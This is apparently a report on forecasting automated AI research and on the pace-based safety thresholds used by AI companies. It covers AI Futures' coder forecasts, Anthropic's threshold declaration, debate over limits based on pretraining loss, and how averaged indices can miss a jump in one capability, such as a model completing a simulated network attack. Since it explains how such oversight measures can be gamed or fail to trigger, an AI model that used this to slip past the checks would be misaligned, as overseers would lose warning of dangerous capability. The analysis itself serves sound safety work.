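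In a later update, AI Futures Project wrote that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including this sensitivity and the uncertainty about which horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The coding uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially.

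Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range that AI Futures cites from a METR study, the same calculation would give 33 months.

The doubling time is another single constant estimated from different groups. It comes partly from Anthropic surveys where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median from a sample selected for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean for a later model. Taken at face value, the two figures imply a doubling time of two months. AI Futures adjusted this to about 3.5 months because the later model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to other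 researchers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures considers somewhat encouraging. But the methods share much of the same model and the same people chose the parameters, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. AI Futures says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

Companies use similar constants to decide when automated AI research has become dangerous. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies of three companies in July 2026:

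| Company | Pace that meets the threshold | Baseline | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double, whether observed or expected | Progress without significant help from AI | Automation plausibly causes much of the increase |
| OpenAI | A new generation's improvement in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes it, sustainably for several months |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | The company has used the model to speed up AI development |

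Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of progress at five times the trend for at least three months. They show that this adds a year's worth of normal progress beyond the trend, as much as doubling the pace for a year. But the two rules are equivalent only over those periods. A doubled pace that lasted two years would add two years' worth of progress without ever meeting the five-times rule.

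They apply the rule using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast and did not cross the proposed threshold.

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates for two possible breaks. Growth was 1.86 times as fast as before with a break at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.6. A rule that requires the pace to double would be met only if the break is placed at Opus 4.6.

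Whether progress crosses a pace threshold also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that capability scores have no fixed unit of improvement. For example, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a constant pace on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, the pace of the same trend doubles every seven months and reaches about five times the original after 16 months.

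Different measures of progress can disagree too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The change was much larger in OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity, a form of this loss, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. That would cross the threshold of a five-times rule based on this measure. However, the data cover only 13 models, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase.

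#### Anthropic's threshold and Kaplan's reply to OpenAI

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

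A good reason to act on expected progress is that waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Anterola and colleagues note that a measured speed-up is out of date by the time a model comes out, since developers made the improvement before that model could help them. But a threshold based on expected progress also depends on the company's forecast. METR's published range for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analyses, so a company that wanted to delay could probably find a defensible estimate below two.

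The following month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed a different single measure, pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

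*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a problem that Lorica says Anthropic has raised.

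Companies could game such a limit as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but be almost as useful. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could be part of a wider set of rules.

### When one group crosses the line first

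A fast-growing group of tasks can become dangerous while the average looks normal. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten kinds of task. If nine improve at their usual pace and one improves ten times as fast, the index improves only 1.9 times as fast as before. To reach a safety threshold of five times the index's usual pace, the fast group would have to improve at 41 times its own usual pace.

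Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues report that it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, completed it in none. If the two models were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 90 comparisons. Yet Mythos Preview was well below the proposed five-times line on the general index.

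Companies can deal with this by setting separate thresholds for separate dangers, and to some extent they do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold at the time, and a threshold for the pace of AI research was not meant to detect a jump in hacking ability, so the result did not trigger any requirement under the policy.

AI research is one group of tasks within a general index. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, models' skill at designing experiments went from doubling every 14 months to doubling every three. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that progress in the ability most relevant to automated research can speed up much more than progress on the index.

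An average can also make a danger look greater than it is. Anterola and colleagues describe biological misuse as a series of stages, some depending mainly on information and others on physical work or practical skill. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of getting through an information stage and a 5% chance of getting through a physical one. If AI raises the first to 90%, the average of the two rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, but the chance of completing both rises only from 2.5% to 4.5%. Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a biological threshold on the stages that hold people back rather than on tests that models have already mastered.

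With separate thresholds, some small groups will appear to speed up by chance. If ten independent groups each have a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Partial pooling would reduce that chance but also make a real jump in one group harder to see. For a serious danger, an unnecessary investigation is probably less harmful than a missed jump.

### What a sound report would show

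A forecast or safety report should give results for each important group next to the overall figure, along with the number of tasks in each group and the number that people have timed. METR already reports the second number for its longest tasks. For a pace threshold, the report should also state the baseline period and the scale, and the company should choose both before it sees the new model's score.

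The report should state the weights as well. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. These weights do not make the mix of tasks match anyone's work. A forecaster making a claim about a particular job should recalculate the result with weights that reflect that job.

Some evidence will have to stay private. METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three separate measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Separate measures are better than one combined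 score because AI could take over more research while oversight got worse.

Intervals should also include the differences between groups. Adding tasks to the second suite reduced the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times METR's estimate to 2.3 times. That interval reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of METR-like tasks. It would keep shrinking as METR added more of them, but it would never account for how far the horizon for a different kind of work might be from the average.

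For growth rates, a rough 95% interval for a group that the forecaster hasn't measured is

$$\bar{g} \pm 1.96\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}$$

Here *ḡ* is the average growth rate across groups, *s* is the standard error of that average and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates between groups. Suppose horizons double twice a year on average, with a standard error of 0.2 doublings and a between-group standard deviation of 0.8. Over two years, the interval for growth at the average rate is 9 to 28 times. The interval for a single new group is 1.7 to 150 times, and it should be wider still if the forecaster estimates *τ* from only a few groups.
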